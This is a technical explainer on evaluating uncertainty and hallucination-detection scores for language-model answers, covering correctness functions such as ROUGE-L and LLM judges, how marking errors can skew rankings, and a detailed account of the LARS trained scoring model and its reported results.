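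ROUGE-L, a metric designed for evaluating summaries, scores an answer by its overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is the length divided by the number of words in the reference. Most uncertainty papers use F1, the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Lisbon", the answer "They met in Lisbon" has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.40. Adding six more words to the answer would lower F1 to 0.18, even if the answer were still correct.

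A test that needs each answer marked right or wrong must also set a cutoff. The original tests of semantic entropy and TokenSAR used a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.5, which would reject "They met in Lisbon". Some researchers use cutoffs as low as 0.1. With a lower cutoff, more wrong answers count as right, and some do even at 0.5. One TriviaQA question asks which monarch reigned while David Lloyd George was prime minister, and the reference is "King George V". "King George VI" shares two of its three words with the reference, so its F1 is 0.67. Using recall alone removes the penalty for long answers, but then a model could get full marks by answering "Lisbon, Porto or Madrid".

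Other correctness functions try to compare meanings. BERTScore and SentenceBERT convert the answer and the reference into vectors and measure how similar the vectors are. AlignScore uses a RoBERTa model trained on tasks such as fact verification and paraphrase detection to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the answer agrees with the reference. A language model can also judge whether the answer is correct when prompted with the question, the reference and the answer. Yaldiz and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, for this.

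### How well the marks agree with people

Yaldiz and colleagues had one person mark answers without seeing GPT-3.5-turbo's marks, and the two agreed 96 per cent of the time. They don't say how many answers the person marked. If it was 100, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 90 to 98 per cent. Because only one person took part, the check also can't show how often two people would have disagreed.

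*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) reports a more informative check of its judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Two people independently marked 400 short answers from GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, half of them correct and half incorrect. They agreed on 97.5 per cent. The judge agreed with one of them on 98.8 per cent and with the other on 96.2 per cent, about as often as they agreed with each other. It agreed with people equally well on its own answers and on GPT-4o's, so there was no sign that it favoured its own. The check didn't cover the study's long answers, which Gemini-2.5-Flash split into claims and marked against Wikipedia.

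*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared several correctness functions with human judgments. Four annotators marked each of 450 one-sentence answers from Qwen2.5-7B. A larger Qwen model used as a judge and AlignScore agreed with the annotators best, followed by ROUGE-L recall. Several other functions did badly, and some agreed no better than chance because a poorly chosen cutoff had labelled nearly all answers the same way. The best cutoff also varied between question sets.

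In both studies, the annotators compared answers with the reference instead of checking the facts, and Santilli and colleagues told theirs not to use their own knowledge. High agreement with the annotators therefore means that a judge is good at recognising rewordings of the reference answer. This doesn't help when the reference is wrong, as when it names Jazmyn as Justin Bieber's brother.

### How marking errors change the winner

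Marking errors do limited damage if they are random. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a simple formula for the case in which every mark has the same probability p of being wrong:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and p = 0.04, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.82, and a true AUROC of 0.75 is measured as 0.73. Both move towards 0.5, but the better measure still has the higher AUROC.

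The order can change when errors in marking answers depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues prove this in general and use answer length as their main example. The sequence probability makes long answers look uncertain. ROUGE-L F1 also tends to fall as an answer grows, so a long answer is more likely to be marked wrong. Suppose one model answers "Lisbon" and another "They met in Lisbon", and both are right. With a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.5, the longer answer is marked wrong, and its sequence probability will usually be lower too. The sequence probability then gets credit for detecting an error that the model didn't make. A measure that tends to give long answers more confidence would lose credit for the same reason.

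Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven correctness functions, using four models and four question sets. They included the answer's length in tokens and in characters as uncertainty scores. These length scores competed well with the other measures when functions based on word overlap or vectors marked the answers, but came last when AlignScore or the language-model judge did. The relative rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes also changed greatly with the correctness function. The functions that agreed best with people produced more stable rankings.

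Ielanskyi and colleagues examined how much a researcher could improve a favourite uncertainty measure's results just by choosing how answers are marked. They counted how often each measure ranked in the top three on question answering, first using the average over several judges and then using the correctness function that suited it best.

| Uncertainty measure | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favourable function |
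| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56% | 67% |
| Sequence probability | 38% | 69% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Minimum token probability | 13% | 50% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

The minimum token probability goes from one of the weaker measures to one of the stronger ones, even though its scores don't change. A researcher could produce the same effect unintentionally by trying two or three correctness functions and reporting the one with the clearest results.

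Answer length still does fairly well when judges do the marking, although it came last in the results of Santilli and colleagues. Different questions and models may explain the disagreement. Length can also be a sign of error, for instance if a model rambles when it lacks the information to answer. A correlation between length and uncertainty is a problem for the test only if the marks are wrong for long answers.

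Judges seem to be the best general choice for free text, but the same judge can give a different mark when someone changes the prompt or runs the judge again. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that, with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measure's AUROC could reach 0.04, or about plus or minus 0.08 at 95 per cent confidence. That is as large as many differences that papers report. The team recommends calculating AUROC separately for several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and more than about ten brought little further benefit.

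They also tried judges on COLLIE, a set of text-writing tasks with fixed constraints that a program can check. A text can meet all the constraints and have nothing in common with the reference. Only the largest judges, with a specially adapted prompt, ranked the uncertainty measures even roughly as the program did. An exact check is the safer choice where one exists, as it does for these tasks and for code that comes with tests.

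### Why trained scorers are more exposed

A trained scorer learns to predict the thousands of marks it is trained on, including the wrong ones. If a judge tends to accept answers that repeat the question, the scorer can learn to give such answers high scores, which count as successes when the same judge marks the test. A fixed formula can benefit from marking errors only by accident. LARS could benefit from them through training, because GPT-3.5-turbo marked both its training answers and its test answers, and LARS takes the words of the answer as input as well as their probabilities.

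Stacey and colleagues tested how the source of the training marks affects a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Using Llama 3.1-8B, they trained one probe on marks from AlignScore and another on marks from a language-model judge. They then tested both probes against AlignScore, on questions from the same sets as the training questions.

| Marks used for training | PRR, short answers | PRR, long answers |
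| --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Language-model judge | 0.66 | −0.08 |

For short answers, it made little difference whether the probe was trained on AlignScore's correctness labels or the judge's. For long answers, the probe trained on the judge's labels did slightly worse than chance. This shows that the two sets of labels reflected quite different standards of correctness on long answers, though not which set was closer to the truth. The choice of labels also affects how well a probe transfers to new questions.

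An experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues bears on the same problem, although they ran it to find out whether LARS could do without labelled data. They had a larger model, Llama3-70b, judge Llama3-8b's answers to TriviaQA questions, then trained LARS on those marks. This version had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.872 for LARS trained on GPT-3.5-turbo's marks and 0.799 for MARS, the best formula that uses one answer per question. GPT-3.5-turbo marked the test answers, so LARS beat these formulas even when it was trained on a different judge's marks. Some of the drop from 0.872 may come from LARS no longer learning GPT-3.5-turbo's marking habits, and some from Llama3-70b's less accurate marks. Either way, a shared judge is unlikely to explain the whole gain on short answers. A stronger test would have people mark a sample of the test answers and calculate AUROC for LARS and the formulas on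 that sample.

A similar problem can arise without any training. Some uncertainty methods ask a language model how confident it is in an answer. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model also grades the answers, its grading errors will probably resemble the errors in its confidence estimates, and the method will look better than it is.

### What a fair comparison needs

When a trained scorer outperforms a formula, the result shows that labelled answers are useful, but not that this scorer makes the best use of them. Testing that requires comparing it with other methods that use the same labels. Yaldiz and colleagues include one such method, a probe called SAPLMA, which they trained on the same amount of data. A researcher could also use the labels to choose the best formula for each question set.

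Researchers have to choose a scoring method before they test it. Chauhan and colleagues compare trained combinations of uncertainty measures with the best single measure, which they pick using the test answers. They rightly point out that this favours the single measure, because nobody could make that choice in practice. But their main comparison also uses the best of four ways of combining the measures, which gives the combinations a similar but smaller advantage. For short answers, the single measure is the best of 17. The comparison would be fairer if they chose both the single measure and the combination on separate validation data.

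The methods being compared should also use the same number of sampled answers, or the comparison should at least report the difference in computation. The combinations in this study can use ten extra answers per prompt. Combinations limited to the token probabilities of one answer brought little benefit, so comparing a full combination with a formula such as LNS would partly measure the value of sampling. Yaldiz and colleagues keep the number of samples equal. They also report results for LARS and the formulas on a single answer, which is the clearest comparison of scoring functions.

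Repeating the experiment shows how much of a difference is due to chance. All the LARS results come from a single run, so they don't show how much a different random start or training sample would change them. Chance differences are also larger on smaller tests. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 on 1,000 questions, about the size of the GSM8K test, has a standard error of roughly 0.016. An AUROC of 0.85 on the 9,000 TriviaQA questions has a standard error of about 0.004. A gap of 0.10 on TriviaQA is therefore too large to come from the choice of test questions, but a gap of 0.02 on GSM8K might not be. Chauhan and colleagues split their data at random 25 times, using 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing, and report averages with confidence intervals. This is much better than a single run, although the intervals may be too narrow because the 25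 test sets overlap.

Many papers also leave out simple baselines. In a survey of work on how well probes handle new data, Stacey and colleagues found that 46 per cent of papers lacked a strong baseline that needs no labels, and 61 per cent lacked a strong trained one. They recommend including a method based on token probabilities and a small network that takes activations from the middle of the model as input. In their own tests on short answers from Gemma-2-9B, with training and test questions from the same datasets, the best trained probe had a PRR of 0.66, only slightly above the 0.64 for plain sequence probability. Several other probes scored well below that, including one at 0.34. The main LARS comparisons leave out sequence probability, although it takes almost no computation.

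## How a trained scoring function works: the LARS model

LARS runs the question, the tokens of one answer and their probabilities through RoBERTa-base instead of combining them with a formula. RoBERTa-base is a transformer with 125 million parameters that researchers at Facebook released in 2019. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates the vectors layer by layer, letting the vector at one position depend on those at others. RoBERTa produces no text, so it can use the tokens on both sides of a position, while a chat model can use only earlier tokens because it has to produce the next one. RoBERTa's developers trained it to fill in hidden words in a large collection of English text. Yaldiz and colleagues chose a network trained this way because a score may depend on grammar and meaning, which would be hard to learn from a few thousand marked answers alone.

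### One answer, from text to score

Take the answer "They met in Lisbon" again, with token probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.40. LARS processes it as follows:

1. The tokens of the question come first.
2. The answer's tokens come next, each followed by a special probability token that shows roughly how probable it was. If P2 stands for a fairly low probability and P6 for a high one, the sequence is: They, P4, met, P5, in, P6, Lisbon, P2.
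3. RoBERTa processes the whole sequence in one pass.
4. A linear layer, which Yaldiz and colleagues added on top, turns the result into one number.

If h is the vector of 768 numbers that RoBERTa passes to this last layer, the output is

o = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training. The output o is a logit, which can be any positive or negative number, and a higher value means the answer is more likely to be correct.

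Because each probability comes right after its token in the input, LARS can treat a probability of 0.40 on "Lisbon" differently from the same probability on "They". It can also use the words themselves, for example by giving a low score to an answer containing "might" even when all its token probabilities are high.

### Turning a probability into a vector

RoBERTa takes a vector of 768 numbers at every position, but a probability is only one number. Multiplying a fixed vector by the probability would give nearly the same input for 0.90 and 0.99. RoBERTa also rescales every input vector to a standard size before the first layer, which would remove much of the remaining difference. Writing the probability as text, such as "0.95", would take several tokens, and RoBERTa would have to learn from the marked answers what those digits meant for the word before them.

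Yaldiz and colleagues divide the range of token probabilities, from 0 to 1, into k parts and give each part its own vector. They place the cuts at quantiles of the training data, so that each part holds about the same number of tokens. Because chat models give many tokens probabilities close to 1, quantiles divide that end of the range more finely than parts of equal width would. Eight equal parts, for example, would put every probability above 0.875 in the same part.

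The vectors use what the paper calls few-hot encoding. The vector for part r has length d, with a 1 in the positions from (r − 1)d/k to rd/k and a 0 everywhere else. Positions are numbered from 0, and each range excludes its last number. For k = 8 and d = 768, each part gets 768/8 = 96 positions, so the third part fills the positions from 2 × 96 = 192 to 3 × 96 = 288. The table shows all eight parts, with invented cuts.

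| Part | Probabilities | Positions set to 1 | Tokens in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 0.35 | 0 to 96 | |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.62 | 96 to 192 | Lisbon (0.40) |
| 3 | 0.62 to 0.81 | 192 to 288 | |
| 4 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 288 to 384 | They (0.90) |
| 5 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 384 to 480 | met (0.95) |
| 6 | 0.97 to 0.993 | 480 to 576 | in (0.99) |
| 7 | 0.993 to 0.999 | 576 to 672 | |
| 8 | 0.999 to 1 | 672 to 768 | |

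Finally, they divide all the vectors by a fixed number, so that their length is similar to that of RoBERTa's ordinary token vectors.

This encoding loses some information. With these cuts, LARS would give "They met in Lisbon" the same score if "Lisbon" had a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.40, because both probabilities belong to part 2. LNS and the product would both change.

The vectors also don't show which parts are next to each other. No two overlap, so part 1 is as far from part 2 as it is from part 8, and the network has to learn from the marked answers that part 8 means a higher probability than part 7. Nothing in the design forces the score to rise when a token's probability does. In the weighted products behind LNS, MARS and TokenSAR, raising a token's probability never lowers the score if the weights stay the same. LARS can learn exceptions to that rule, which is useful if, say,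 high probabilities on dates are weaker evidence of a correct answer than high probabilities on names, but it can also learn false exceptions if it has too little data.

### What the training minimises

Training LARS requires a set of questions with reference answers and the chat model whose answers it will score. Yaldiz and colleagues took about 13,000 questions each from the training sets of TriviaQA and Natural Questions and had the chat model answer every question six times, once greedily and five times by sampling. GPT-3.5-turbo marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. After they removed repeated answers, about 60,000 question-answer pairs remained for each dataset. For GSM8K they used the whole training set, about 8,000 problems. They usually trained a separate LARS for each combination of chat model and dataset, though for some experiments they merged TriviaQA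 and Natural Questions.

Training starts from the logit o, which the sigmoid function turns into a number q between 0 and 1:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−o))

With the mark g equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the binary cross-entropy loss is

L = −[g log q + (1 − g) log(1 − q)]

If LARS gives the Lisbon answer a logit of 0.4, q is 0.60, and the loss is 0.51 if the answer is right and 0.91 if it is wrong. With a q of 0.99, the loss would be 0.01 for a right answer and 4.6 for a wrong one, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. After each small batch of answers, the training program adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

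Suppose many answers look the same to LARS and a share a of them are right. Their average loss is

−a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

The derivative of the loss with respect to q is −a/q + (1 − a)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = a, so the loss is lowest when q equals the share of right answers. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, q would be the probability that GPT-3.5-turbo marks an answer right, given the input to LARS. Then q would be useful for ranking answers and calibrated on data like the training data.

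Removing repeated answers changes the make-up of the training set. Six answers to each of 13,000 questions make 78,000, of which roughly 18,000 were repeats. A question that gets six different answers therefore contributes six times as many training pairs as one that gets the same answer every time. Models tend to be wrong more often on questions they answer inconsistently, so the share of right answers in training is probably lower than among the greedy answers that users see, and q may be too low for those greedy answers. This need not harm the ranking, but it is one reason to check q before reading it as a probability.

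The remaining settings are ordinary for a network of this size. Yaldiz and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of eight answers, or about 7,500 adjustments per pass through 60,000 pairs. They made five passes. Further passes, up to ten, led to overfitting, in which the network fitted the training answers more closely but did worse on new ones.

### Using the score inside entropy

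The Confidence method uses −o as the uncertainty of the greedy answer. Replacing o with q would not change the ranking, because q always rises with o.

Yaldiz and colleagues substitute the LARS score for the answer's probability in the formulas for entropy and semantic entropy. These formulas take the logarithm of the probability, and a negative logit has no logarithm, so the logit must first be converted. The paper doesn't say how. The natural choice is q, since it lies between 0 and 1. Entropy is then the negative average of log q over the sampled answers. Another option is e^o, whose logarithm is just o. The choice can change how questions are ranked. Suppose two sampled answers to one question have logits of 4 and −2, and two answers to another question both have a logit of 1. With e^o, the two questions tie, because both pairs have an average logit of 1. With q, the entropy is 1.07 for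 the first question and 0.31 for the second, because, compared with a logit of 1, log q falls more at −2 than it rises at 4. Anyone repeating these experiments would need to know which conversion the original code used.

Using LARS scores in semantic entropy also changes what the formula means. Adding up the sequence probabilities of several wordings gives the probability that the model writes one of them. A LARS score q instead estimates whether an answer is right, and if one of three equivalent wordings is right, so are the other two. Adding q-values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gives 2.4, which is not a probability, and the "entropy" of that single group is −0.88, although the entropy of separate answers can't be negative. The result can still rank questions well, since agreement between samples and high scores both lower it, but it is better to think of it as a combined score than as an entropy.

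### Which design choices mattered

Yaldiz and colleagues compared several versions of LARS. They report each result from a single run, so small differences between versions may be due to chance. They also mention no separate validation data for choosing the settings, so the chosen settings may fit the test questions slightly too well.

They also tested adding each probability vector to its token's vector instead of placing it after the token, which halves the number of positions the answer takes up. Separate vectors worked better, especially with Confidence, where the paper reports an average advantage of 0.15 AUROC. That number looks like a misprint. On TriviaQA with Llama2-7b, the standard LARS has an AUROC of 0.851, so subtracting 0.15 would leave about 0.70, well below the 0.751 of MARS. But the same passage of the paper states that the added version still clearly beats the hand-designed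 functions, which would fit an advantage of 0.015 much better.

They also tried adjusting the probability vectors during training and starting from random vectors with no zeros. Fixed few-hot vectors gave better and more stable results, though the paper gives no numbers. The reason isn't obvious, because random vectors of length 768 centred on zero also hardly overlap, so the network should be able to tell them apart almost as easily. In the version that adds these vectors to the tokens, the best results came from vectors that began as few-hot and changed during training, perhaps because a fixed block of ones interferes with the token's meaning.

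With too few parts, LARS can't distinguish very different probabilities. With too many, each vector appears in fewer training examples, and the network can start fitting accidental differences between neighbouring parts. Eight parts generally worked best in tests with two chat models and two question sets.

To choose the network, Yaldiz and colleagues trained four versions on Llama3-8b's answers to TriviaQA questions. These were the base and large sizes of RoBERTa and of BERT, an older network from Google. RoBERTa did better than BERT at both sizes. The large BERT (336 million parameters) improved on the base version (110 million), but the large RoBERTa (355 million) did worse than the base one (125 million). They didn't search thoroughly for good settings for the large RoBERTa, so this result doesn't show that extra size is useless. The BERT versions were "uncased", meaning that they convert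 all text to lower case. That removes a clue to which words are names and may account for some of RoBERTa's advantage over BERT.

Yaldiz and colleagues also tried a more drastic simplification. They condensed the text into one fixed vector with a sentence encoder, attached the list of token probabilities and trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, on the result. With Confidence, Llama2-7b and TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.666, lower than that of a similar network that received only the probabilities. This network has both the words and the probabilities but no direct way to connect "Lisbon" with its probability of 0.40. The transformer can make that connection, and the test suggests that this matters a good deal, although the plain network may also have had trouble with such a long input.

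### What it costs

Most of the work in using LARS comes before it scores its first answer. Training one LARS on about 13,000 questions takes roughly 4 hours on a 40 GB Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Labelling the data takes about 30 hours on the same processor for each chat model and question set. GPT-3.5-turbo is available only as an online service, so most of those hours presumably went into generating the answers. A new language adds to this work. For the tests in Turkish, German and Spanish, Yaldiz and colleagues machine-translated the 13,000 TriviaQA questions and generated and marked new answers in each language.

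LARS outperformed the best hand-designed scoring function on TriviaQA with only 1,000 labelled questions, and it kept improving as the number grew. It can also be trained without reference answers. In the experiment with Llama3-70b as the marker, that model judged Llama3-8b's answers without them. Yaldiz and colleagues also had Llama3-8b judge its own answers this way. The table compares each resulting LARS with using the marking model's own judgement as the score.

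| Model that marked the training answers | AUROC of its own judgement | AUROC of LARS trained on its marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-70b | 0.746 | 0.837 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.635 | 0.809 |

LARS can outperform the model that labels its training data because some of that model's errors cancel out over thousands of answers, and because LARS also uses the token probabilities. When Llama3-8b labeled its own answers, however, LARS scored only 0.01 higher than MARS, which needs no labels, so good labels still make a large difference.

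LARS scores an answer in one pass through 125 million parameters. This takes a small fraction of the computation that a chat model with 7 billion parameters uses to write the answer, and about as much as MARS needs for its helper network. Entropy and semantic entropy need a LARS pass for every sampled answer, but generating the samples takes far more computation. Yaldiz and colleagues contrast LARS with Lynx, a hallucination detector made by fine-tuning a generative model of up to 70 billion parameters on data that human experts curated.

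LARS needs token probabilities but not the chat model's internal activations, so it can work with commercial models whose providers supply those probabilities. In *TruthTorchLM*, Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025) present a software library with more than 30 methods for judging answers, and they use LARS on both OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B. The library's page on PyPI, the Python package index (*TruthTorchLM*), shows how to call LARS without training it first. A team that does this avoids labelling data, but its scorer has been trained on other people's questions and answers. The *LARS Model page* by duygunuryldz on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, lists the training data for a trial version as TriviaQA, GSM8K and a version of Natural Questions.

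The input length is also limited. RoBERTa-base accepts at most 512 tokens, and the probability tokens double the space an answer takes up. A 30-token question therefore leaves room for an answer of about 240 tokens, which is plenty for trivia but not enough for an essay.

LARS computes its score from millions of parameters and has no readable token weights like those of MARS and TokenSAR. Someone could change the probability part of one token and run LARS again to see how far the score moves, but the result would apply only to that answer. This makes it harder to notice when LARS has learned something it shouldn't have. Yaldiz and colleagues warn that LARS may carry biases from its training data into its scores, for example about gender, ethnicity or age. If a chat model was often wrong about people with a certain kind of name in the training questions, LARS could learn to rate any answer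 containing such a name as less reliable, even when the answer is right.

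## What LARS gained and where the gain comes from

Yaldiz and colleagues ran their main tests on five open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b from 2023, and Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b from early 2024. All five are more than two years old and small by current standards. The researchers instructed the models to give "precise, short, one sentence answers", so the results are about brief replies.

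### Results on familiar kinds of question

In these tests, LARS was trained on a dataset's training questions and then scored answers to other questions from the same dataset. The table gives the AUROC values for Llama3-8b. Among the methods in the table, Eccentricity measures how much five sampled answers differ in meaning and ignores their token probabilities. p(True) prompts the chat model with its own sampled answers to judge whether the main answer is true. SAPLMA is a probe trained on the same amount of labelled data as LARS.

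| Method | Extra sampled answers | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LNS | none | 0.748 | 0.697 | 0.686 |
| MARS | none | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.713 |
| TokenSAR | none | 0.792 | 0.717 | 0.719 |
| SAPLMA | none | 0.736 | 0.713 | not reported |
| LARS | none | 0.872 | 0.812 | 0.836 |
| Semantic entropy with LNS | five | 0.835 | 0.759 | 0.633 |
| Eccentricity | five | 0.853 | 0.775 | 0.664 |
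| p(True) | five | 0.842 | 0.761 | 0.797 |
| Semantic entropy with LARS | five | 0.866 | 0.794 | 0.715 |

On TriviaQA, MARS put about 20 of every 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order, and LARS about 13. The other four models showed the same pattern. With one answer per question, LARS beat the best of the three formulas by an average of about 0.10 on TriviaQA, 0.10 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on GSM8K. Its smallest lead for any model on any dataset was 0.07.

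LARS's lead on TriviaQA was smallest for Llama3-8b, where LNS worked fairly well, and largest for Gemma-7b, where LNS scored only 0.628. LARS varied much less, from 0.819 to 0.872 across the five models. It seems to depend less than the formulas do on how informative a model's probabilities are, which would make sense if it gets much of its information from the words.

LARS has a smaller advantage over methods that sample extra answers. Semantic entropy with LNS scores is about 0.05 behind LARS on TriviaQA, averaged over the five models. Eccentricity and a similar measure called Degree Matrix, neither of which uses labels, come closer. The better of the two is 0.03 behind on average and 0.02 behind for Llama3-8b. A team that can generate five extra answers per question would therefore gain rather little accuracy on trivia from training LARS. The gain would be much larger for a team that can't,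 because LARS needs only the answer the user sees.

Sampling also adds little when LARS scores the answers. On TriviaQA, no sampling method with LARS scores beat LARS on a single answer by more than about 0.015 AUROC, and some did slightly worse. On GSM8K, combining LARS with semantic entropy sharply lowered AUROC, from 0.836 to 0.715 for Llama3-8b. Yaldiz and colleagues blame the step that compares the answers' meanings. Models built to compare sentences can treat "She sold 72 clips" and "She sold 74 clips" as nearly the same, although at most one is correct.

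On GSM8K the formulas were barely better than chance for several models. LNS had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.57 for Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Gemma-7b. LARS reached about 0.71 for these three, a large gain, but it still put nearly three in ten pairs of correct and incorrect answers in the wrong order. For Llama3-8b, p(True), the model's own judgement of its answer, came within 0.04 of LARS. For the other four models p(True) fell further short, with AUROCs from about chance to 0.665.

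### Where 16 per cent and 0.231 come from

In the abstract of the published paper, Yaldiz and colleagues claim "improvements of up to 16% AUROC score" without naming the baseline. The figure most likely comes from the test of the entropy method on GSM8K with Llama2-7b, where LARS had an AUROC of 0.701 and TokenSAR, the best formula, had 0.537. This difference of 0.164 is the largest between LARS and the best formula in the paper's detailed results, so it matches the claim if 16% means an AUROC increase of 0.16.

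The 16 per cent figure could also be a relative gain. For Llama2-13b on TriviaQA, LARS's 0.846 is 16 per cent higher than TokenSAR's 0.728. But Gemma-7b's relative gain on the same questions is 19 per cent, so 16 per cent would not be the maximum.

The other headline number, given in the body of the paper, is a gain of 0.231 over LNS. It matches the results in a 2024 version, where LNS had an AUROC of 0.604 for Gemma-7b on TriviaQA and LARS had 0.835. A later version repeats the claim, but its tables give 0.628 and 0.819 for the same comparison, a gain of 0.191. That is the largest AUROC gain over LNS in the later tables, tied with the gain for Llama2-13b. The sentence was probably left unchanged when the Gemma results were updated. Next to it is a claimed gain of 0.46 in PRR, but the largest in the later tables is 0.41, again for Gemma-7b.

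Both headline numbers are maximums from tests in which the formula did badly. The average gain of about 0.10 over the best formula better reflects what training achieved on these datasets.

### What the words and the probabilities contribute

To find out which inputs LARS needs, Yaldiz and colleagues trained versions with some inputs missing, using Llama2-7b's answers to TriviaQA. The text-only version was RoBERTa trained on just the question and answer. The probability-only version was a plain neural network with two hidden layers that received only the list of token probabilities.

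| Scoring function | AUROC, one answer | PRR, one answer | AUROC in semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LNS | 0.697 | 0.481 | 0.795 |
| MARS | 0.751 | 0.576 | 0.797 |
| Probabilities only | 0.721 | 0.372 | 0.799 |
| Text only | 0.750 | 0.581 | 0.817 |
| LARS without the question | 0.832 | 0.720 | 0.836 |
| LARS | 0.851 | 0.760 | 0.849 |

Training a plain network on probabilities alone gained very little. The network ranked answers slightly better than LNS by AUROC, but its PRR was much lower, meaning it made more mistakes among the answers it scored as most certain. This version should have done well if LARS had only learned a better way to average the probabilities. However, LARS is a transformer, so the two differ in more than their inputs, and a different network might have got more out of the probabilities.

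The text-only result is more surprising, because this scorer ranked Llama2-7b's answers as well as MARS did without access to the model's probabilities. It could have done so in several ways. RoBERTa learned some facts from its training text and may recognise a few wrong answers, although a network of its size can't store much trivia. It can also detect refusals, hedges and answers that don't address the question, and learn which kinds of question Llama2-7b tends to get wrong.

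A scorer can reach a respectable AUROC by predicting which questions a model gets wrong, without using the model's answers. Suppose half the questions are about capital cities, on which a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and half are about minor film roles, on which it is right 40 per cent of the time. A scorer that gives every capital-city answer 0.8 and every film answer 0.4 has an AUROC of 0.71. Its scores are also calibrated on this mixture of questions, but it gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same score as answers to a question about the capital of Australia.

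Removing the question from LARS's input lowered AUROC by only 0.019, and Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that LARS could do without the question when computation is scarce. This small drop doesn't settle how much LARS relies on the question's difficulty, because LARS could still have estimated difficulty from the answer. The chat models wrote full sentences, which often repeat the question. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" reveals the topic as well as the question does.

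Two further tests would help. Training RoBERTa on the question alone would show how well a scorer can do on TriviaQA by judging only difficulty. The second test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Difficulty is identical for all of these answers, so a scorer that had learned only difficulty would do no better than guessing. This test would need no new labels, because the training data for LARS already contain up to six different answers per question.

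Even if difficulty explains much of the text-only result, it can hardly explain why LARS does so much better with both inputs. A rough calculation shows what simply adding the two kinds of evidence would achieve. Assume that the text-only and probability-only scores are independent and that each follows a bell curve of equal width for right and wrong answers. Each AUROC then corresponds to a number of standard deviations z, which is 0.67 for 0.750 and 0.59 for 0.721. The best combination of the two scores has

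z = √(0.67² + 0.59²) = 0.89

and an AUROC of 0.81. LARS reached 0.851. Real scores would probably overlap in what they measure, since hard questions tend to produce low probabilities, and adding them would then give less than 0.81.

The remaining 0.04 or so is some evidence that LARS treats each probability differently depending on the word it belongs to, as its design is meant to allow. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it compares single runs for one model and one dataset, and the probability-only network may be weak.

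The text-only scorer also did well when used in semantic entropy, where its AUROC of 0.817 beat all three formulas. Semantic entropy uses the scores of several answers to the same question, and its grouping step adds information about whether those answers agree. The scorer's result is evidence that the model's probabilities aren't always necessary. LARS still beat the text-only scorer with every method, but its lead fell from 0.10 on a single answer to 0.03 in semantic entropy.

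### Fewer labels and weaker labels

The main burden of using LARS is labelling answers, so it matters how many labels it needs and how accurate they must be. On TriviaQA, 1,000 training questions were enough for LARS to beat the best formula. Those questions came with reference answers, but the generated answers still had to be marked against them. The full training set had about 4.6 different answers per question, so 1,000 questions would need roughly 4,600 marks. A language model can do this cheaply when it has reference answers to compare with, but a person would need many days.

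Much of LARS's lead over MARS depends on the accuracy of its training labels. With labels from Llama3-70b instead of GPT-3.5-turbo, LARS kept about half of that lead and reached an AUROC of 0.837. With Llama3-8b's labels of its own answers, it kept about a seventh and reached 0.809.

Yaldiz and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa can learn despite wrong marks because pretraining has already given it some knowledge of language. Random errors also tend to cancel out, unlike systematic ones. If Llama3-8b has learned a popular misconception, it will give it as an answer and then mark it as correct, and LARS will learn to score it as reliable. This may be why self-marking lost so much more than marking by the larger model.

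### Turkish, German and Spanish

On the translated TriviaQA questions, with a separate LARS for each language and entropy over five samples, LARS had an AUROC of 0.814 in Turkish, 0.827 in German and 0.835 in Spanish. That is between 0.07 and 0.09 higher than TokenSAR. LARS did slightly better on a single answer:

| Method | English | Turkish | German | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LNS | 0.748 | 0.714 | 0.727 | 0.704 |
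| MARS | 0.799 | 0.720 | 0.747 | 0.728 |
| TokenSAR | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.779 | 0.761 |
| LARS | 0.872 | 0.831 | 0.843 | 0.852 |
| Eccentricity, five samples | 0.853 | 0.732 | 0.805 | 0.813 |

LARS was clearly the best method in Turkish, German and Spanish. Its lead over MARS grew from 0.07 in English to between 0.10 and 0.12 in these languages, which supports the argument that MARS relies too heavily on English tools. Its lead over TokenSAR was 0.08 in both English and Turkish, a little less in German and a little more in Spanish. So training gave LARS roughly the same advantage over TokenSAR in each language, including Turkish, the one least like English.

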